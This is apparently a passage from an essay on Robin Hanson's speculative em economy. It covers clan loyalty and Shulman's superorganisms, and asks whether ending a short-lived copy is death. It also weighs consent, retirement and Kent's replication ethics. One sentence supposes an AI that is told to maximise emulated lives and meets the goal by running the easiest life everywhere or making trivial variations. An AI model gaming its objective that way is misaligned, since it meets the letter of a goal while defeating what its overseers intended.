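Hanson worries about loyal clans as well as disloyal ones. A Ruth in charge of hiring might choose another Ruth when a John would do the job better, and he expects such nepotism to be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today. Ems would need strong policies against it, and would rely less on professional experts whose judgement a clan could sway. He also thinks that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities, leading to a lot of wasteful lobbying and policy reversals.

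In his Overcoming Bias post *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that farming societies relied heavily on family clans, whose members had strong reasons to help each other. Industry needed people who would move to a new city, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, so industrial societies suppressed the clans, giving up some cooperation for flexibility and specialisation. He expects em firms and cities to make the same trade and avoid depending too much on any one clan.

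The analogy between clans and families is reasonable but not exact. A family business that hires a useless nephew suffers at once, whereas a law firm that hires another copy of Ruth, an excellent lawyer, gets someone equally good. The harm comes when one copy hires another to run the accounts or reviews another's work. Firms would also find it hard to keep clans at a distance while the clans were financing the workers and setting their wages, and Hanson expects clans to buy stakes in firms to build trust.

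### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman expected much tighter unity. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. To keep their values from drifting, he proposed that the group save one em whose loyalty it has tested through staged situations and direct inspection of her software. The group would then run copies of her for short periods, replacing each one with a fresh copy from the same saved state.

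Shulman thought that such a group would outcompete ems who cared about their own survival. It could delete tired workers and failed training experiments without objection, and it could avoid making too many copies without needing a court to enforce the limit. Where wages barely cover running costs, a modest advantage could drive everyone else out of the market. He extended the argument to war. Self-interested ems would consider a first strike disastrous if it destroyed the enemy but retaliation killed 90% of their own population, whereas a superorganism would regard the dead as losses it could soon replace. Loyal copies could also staff police forces and joint teams of treaty inspectors, and eventually hold together a single world authority, which could be good or bad.

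In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that keeping values shared has bigger drawbacks than Shulman allowed. Ems who do different jobs adapt to them, and nobody can merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single version of Ruth gets a decent all-round lawyer who is the best at very little. Shulman does allow new saved versions after training, but the values of each specialised version may then drift. Hanson also argued that evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so pushing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the same gains with smaller drawbacks. At most, he thought, Shulman had shown that organisations of ems might be somewhat larger than organisations today.

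Hanson has the better argument for ordinary work, since resetting a worker's values also erases what she has learned, and an economy of such workers would learn slowly. Shulman's scheme makes more sense for guards, inspectors and soldiers, whose employers may care more about loyalty than new ideas. Hanson partly agrees, because he expects rulers to put spurs in positions of high trust. The war example is also harder to answer with contracts, because it depends on how many deaths a population will accept.

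Hanson suggests instead that ems could agree to the terms of their lives before being copied, including that a copy's life ends when she can no longer pay for it. He thinks this would take much less selection for unusual personalities than devotion to a superorganism would. The agreement would still be hard on the individual em, because Ruth would sign it before she is copied, and a copy who later runs out of money may have several years of her own experiences that she would rather not lose.

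## Is ending a spur a death, and does its consent settle the matter?

Hanson expects ems to see ending a spur as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death. This is a forecast about what ems will believe, and it could come true even if the belief is mistaken.

Hanson distinguishes whether a spur like Ruth's would feel calm about ending from whether she would be right to. In his 2017 TED talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he says a spur could see herself as a new creature with a short life and hate it, or as part of a larger creature who won't remember this part. He expects the second, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along". This is plausible, since an economy in which most workers end by the evening could hardly run if they all dreaded it.

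### The forgotten party

Suppose you take a drug at the start of a party, knowing that you will never remember the evening. As the party winds down, you probably don't think that you are about to die. Hanson built an argument on this in an essay of April 2016, *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, and the blog Nintil (2016) redrew its cases:

1. Someone goes to a party, forgets it and carries on with her life.
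2. She does the same, but the party is somewhere far away.
3. An operator archives an em, runs a spur while the em is switched off, ends the spur and switches the em back on.
4. The em keeps running while the spur works, and then the spur ends.

Hanson treats the distant party and the archived em as the same kind of case. If he is right, anyone who thinks that forgetting a party is not a death should think the same about ending an ordinary spur. Nintil replied that the cases differ, because one person lives through the distant party, while the archived em sleeps as a copy does the work.

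That objection is weaker for ems than it looks. If an operator erased every trace of the party from an em's brain model, he would be left with the same file he could have saved beforehand. Wiping her memory would therefore have the same result as restarting the saved file.

Forgetting an ordinary party, which seems harmless, isn't quite the same as ending a spur. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that no familiar drug returns the brain to its earlier state. If one did, someone who was halfway through a sentence when it took effect would finish the sentence when it wore off. A drinker instead wakes up with a headache and a brain changed by the evening, even if she can't recall any of it.

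A drug that erased as much memory as ending a spur does might not seem harmless. In 4brad's *Squicky memory erasure story with propofol*, a patient describes holding conversations under a sedative and remembering none of them. He thought of the self who had held them as a "fork", who might have felt doomed to "a sort of death" if he had known what was coming. The comparison shows at most that the two cases deserve the same verdict, and one could as easily conclude that complete forgetting is sinister as that ending a spur is harmless.

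The archived em's case also differs from the ordinary spur's. Someone wakes up when the archived em's spur stops, but no one does when Ruth's spur stops at five, because Ruth has been awake all afternoon having experiences of her own. The partygoer can look forward to breakfast even though she won't remember midnight, while Ruth's spur can look forward only to someone very like her having dinner.

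A miserable afternoon is also no less miserable for the spur just because Ruth will never remember it. *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, a paper in the journal Bioethics, similarly argues that a patient who will feel pain during surgery and then forget it has as much reason to fear the pain as one who will remember it.

### What does the spur lose?

One answer is that the spur loses very little, because Ruth survives. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, takes a similar view in the Cold Takes post *What counts as death*. He regards his past and future selves as other people whom he cares about, and he wouldn't mind if someone vaporised him and created a copy elsewhere. But a copy made at that moment would have all his memories, while Ruth doesn't remember the spur's afternoon, so one could agree with Karnofsky about the copy and still doubt that the spur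 loses so little.

*Replication Ethics* (Kent 2019) recounts a more careful argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a person's brain into two new bodies, each of which wakes up with that person's memories and character. He concluded that she would be neither of them, but should regard the operation as about as good as ordinary survival, because her thoughts and plans would carry on and that was what mattered. This is reassuring for Ruth at nine in the morning, because two people will continue from her, but less reassuring for the spur at five, because nobody will continue from the person she has become since nine.

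On a view like Parfit's, then, what the spur loses depends on how different she has become from Ruth. If Ruth has lived fifty subjective years, an hour apart is about one part in 438,000 of her life, and a year is one part in fifty. But time is a crude measure, because a copy who makes a close friend in her third month has something that no other Ruth has.

The opposite view is that each running copy has her own interests. Hanson wrote that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death. Exolymph (2016) objected that the soldier's death "is still a death", because going back to an earlier copy is not the same as continuing to live. On this view, the spur loses every later day she might have had, and Ruth's pleasant evening doesn't make up for that loss.

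That loss is about as large after one hour as after one year, so the two views disagree most about the shortest spurs and less as a copy's life gets longer. After ten years apart, hardly anyone would say that Ruth's survival makes up for the end of the other copy.

The first view is at least defensible for an hour-long spur, since she knows and wants almost nothing that Ruth doesn't. But if the spur wants to go on living, Ruth's survival doesn't give her what she wants.

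### Retirement instead of ending

An operator could retire the spur instead, and under Hanson's assumptions this would be surprisingly cheap. He assumes that the em economy doubles every month. If savings grow as fast, and running an em costs $1 per subjective hour, a $1 fund can pay out about 69 cents a month forever, enough to run the spur at roughly a thousandth of human speed. The clan saves only $1 for each hour it uses a spur, so funding her retirement would use up the whole saving on a one-hour task but only an eighth of it on an eight-hour task.

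These figures depend heavily on the growth rate, which Caplan (Econlib, 2016) called the craziest claim in the book. If the economy doubled every fifteen years, roughly as it does now, the dollar would buy her less than three minutes of experience a year.

Retirement might not last long either. Hanson says a slow retiree's expected lifespan depends on the stability of em civilisation, and he expects the era to last only a year or two of clock time. At a thousandth of human speed, two years would feel like about seventeen and a half hours. That would still roughly triple the life of a spur who had worked for eight hours, which matters a good deal if she has interests of her own, but not much if Ruth's survival is enough.

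Her life would be lonely, though she could talk to other retirees. In the ten minutes she spent over a virtual cup of tea, a Ruth working at a thousand times human speed would live through nineteen years. Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, who know little about the present, can't influence it much and are obsessed with the past.

### Agreeing in the morning

Ruth agreed to all this before the operator copied her, and the spur remembers agreeing. That might seem to settle the matter, especially if nearly every em says the same.

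Alexander explains on Slate Star Codex why nearly every em would see the ending of a copy as no great matter. Some people already think this way. They will volunteer for short tasks, employers will copy them, and everyone else will be outcompeted. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) had already predicted that selection would lead most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short. Nintil rejects the party argument but accepts Hanson's prediction about spurs, adding that even if only Hanson held his views, the em world would be full of copies of him.

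But selection would produce this agreement whether or not ending is a death, so the agreement is no evidence either way. It might not even show what the spurs believe. Selection could favour a willingness to die, as it has in honeybees and ants, rather than a belief that ending isn't death (another point from the comments on Overcoming Bias), so a spur who stops calmly at five may think she is dying for Ruth.

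Consent could still make it permissible to end a spur, even if it doesn't show whether the ending is a death. People often bind their later selves by signing contracts, but we usually let them change their minds about what happens to their bodies. A kidney donor who signed the forms weeks ago can still refuse on the morning of the operation. Ulysses told his crew to ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens, but he lived to be glad that they had, whereas a spur that is ended won't exist afterwards to approve of the decision.

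Ruth's experience is also a poor guide to what she is signing. In the TED talk, Hanson describes an em plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day. Each day, a thousand copies of him actually did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. The plumber remembers some 7,300 mornings, and on each of them he was the copy who continued. He has no memory of being one of the other 999. He could watch recordings of them, since Hanson expects ems to record their lives, but he may have little reason to.

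The spur exists only because Ruth accepted the agreement's terms. If spurs could refuse to end, she would make fewer of them, and most would get no afternoon at all. A defender of the agreement can use this to justify ending the spur. But the same argument would give parents who would never have had a child without some condition the right to end the child's life when the condition lapses, and they have no such right.

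Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, and says that ems who can veto copies feel more ownership of their existence. Neither the right to suicide nor the veto gives a spur the right to continue. A better safeguard would be to ask her again at five and offer retirement if she has changed her mind. If one spur in a hundred accepted, giving each of them a $1 retirement fund would add a cent to the average cost of a spur. If half accepted, it would add fifty cents, and Hanson's prediction about spurs' attitudes would look wrong.

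### Are em lives worth living?

Hanson thinks the em world does well by the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living, and his case doesn't rest on consent alone. Ems would have no hunger or sickness, and they would find most of their jobs at least modestly challenging because machines would do the dullest work. Most ems would be poor, so poverty wouldn't carry the low status it does in a rich society. Ems would also be productive, and productive people tend to be happier. There would be trillions of ems.

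Hanson's attempts to reassure readers don't always help. He notes that nearly all humans and animals in history lived at subsistence level. Caplan replied that a middle-class parent would hardly be comforted to hear this about a child's future.

Hanson asks readers who dislike the em world to try first to see it as its residents do, but he doesn't claim that this must win them over. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes him telling readers who still disown their descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

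The request is fair, but it matters which residents one asks. Like Alexander's em who is always on holiday, the plumber remembers a life of leisure while his copies do nearly all the work. His memories leave out most of the experience in that life. A typical em at a typical moment is working, often as a spur that will have no leisure afterward.

Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are happy working eighteen hours a day, but he argues that material security isn't everything. The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment, and most readers take the book as a warning. He suggests that people may defend their values simply because they are theirs, even if those values are provincial and arbitrary. The residents' contentment therefore can't decide the matter for everyone else, though this doesn't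 refute Hanson, who allows that readers may reject the em world.

Mind tweaks make their contentment still less persuasive. Alexander worries about "wireheading", or directly stimulating the brain's reward centre. Ems who controlled their own switches might stop caring about leisure. If employers held the switches, he thinks it would be worse than slavery, because workers might never want to think about anything except the task. The same switch could make a spur delighted to end at five. With selection, the em at least already held that opinion, whereas a tweak would create it.

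Hanson again relies on brains being hard to alter. He expects ems to have weaker inclinations towards things like art, sex and parenting, but thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. The difficulty of altering brains offers some protection against redesigning a mind, but much less against flooding it with pleasure, which Alexander says surgeons can already do.

Alexander fears that such an economy would eventually serve nobody. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with software. Then banks replace the shareholders, and the customers become other automated companies. Everything keeps growing, but no one is left who wants any of it. He sees almost no interesting difference between that and an em economy that makes full use of tweaks, and he isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious.

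### Does Hanson assume that ems are conscious?

Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Hanson says in the book that he will leave questions of consciousness and identity aside, but he calls ems our descendants and says very little about the biological humans alive at the same time. Caplan, who doesn't think ems would be conscious, thinks this only makes sense if Hanson has already decided that ems are as human as anyone.

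When Caplan pressed him about his values in Econlib (2016), Hanson answered that he was an expert on facts and that his values shouldn't affect the quality of the book, but he then rated some possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave a 2 to a future in which humans continue without AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches the em stage. If biological humans went extinct a year after that, he lowered the score only to 4.9. Caplan was appalled, and Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is an enormous harm when the total is so large, and that valuing only creatures made of atoms with eight protons (oxygen) was "bizarrely numerological".

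Both have a point. A forecast of wages or city sizes needs ems to behave like people, whether or not they feel anything, and a book about the em economy would naturally concentrate on the workers. But in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) calls applying social science the book's core method, and that method can't show whether an em has experiences. Hanson's claim that em lives are worth living does depend on consciousness. His joke about protons is a reason to doubt that the material matters, but it doesn't show that a computer model of a brain feels anything.

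Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* treats doubt about whether ems are conscious as a reason for caution. Some theories suggest that consciousness comes from interactions between parts of the brain, which an emulation might reproduce, but the science is unsettled. If the theories are wrong, replacing humans with ems could remove everything that makes life worth having. Ending a spur would then harm nobody, but this wouldn't help Hanson's case, because the trillions of good lives he describes wouldn't exist either.

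### Do a billion similar lives count a billion times?

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent sets aside doubts about consciousness and asks how much value copies add. In his thought experiment, Alice and several other people are twenty-one and terminally ill, and there is just enough time to scan their brains. One can then either emulate *N* different people for a lifetime each or run Alice's life *N* times. The computers are sealed off from the world, and each run of Alice has the same surroundings and the same "random" events, so all the runs are identical. None of the Alices knows about the others.

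If each life is worth *V* and values simply add up, *N* identical Alices and *N* different people are both worth *N* × *V*, and running the Alices is probably cheaper because it takes only one scan. Kent considers two views that reject this equality. "Replication futility" holds that repeating Alice's life adds nothing after the first time. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker view that *N* Alices are worth less than *N* different people. Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different individuals. He also questions whether it is fair for one person to get all the lives.

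Kent argues that nearly identical lives should count almost the same as identical ones. If one Alice briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, her life can hardly become a whole new source of value. Kent doesn't have a measure of how different two lives must be before they count separately, but he shows why one might need it. An AI told to maximise the number of emulated lives might find the easiest life to emulate and run it everywhere. If exact repeats were forbidden, it would make trivial variations.

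This applies only partly to Hanson's clans. Two Ruths share fifty years of life that happened only once, and their later experiences aren't repeats, because one negotiates with a landlord while the other goes to court. An exact repeat would be more like running the same spur twice on the same lease, with the same inputs, to check for a hardware fault. Hour-long spurs working on a thousand nearly identical leases fall somewhere between, and clan members who have lived apart for decades are much further from Kent's case.

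A world where a thousand clans hold most of the jobs has far less variety than you'd expect from its population. Kent cites Hanson's book when he warns that new kinds of minds could make intelligent life less diverse. Anyone who accepts replication inferiority should therefore discount the value of Hanson's trillions of ems by some unknown amount.

The discount doesn't make it harmless to end a spur, because how much another Ruth adds to the universe doesn't settle what we owe her once she is running. If identical experiences counted only once, a thousand spurs in the same agony would be no worse than one. That is much harder to believe than that a billion happy Alices are a little dull.
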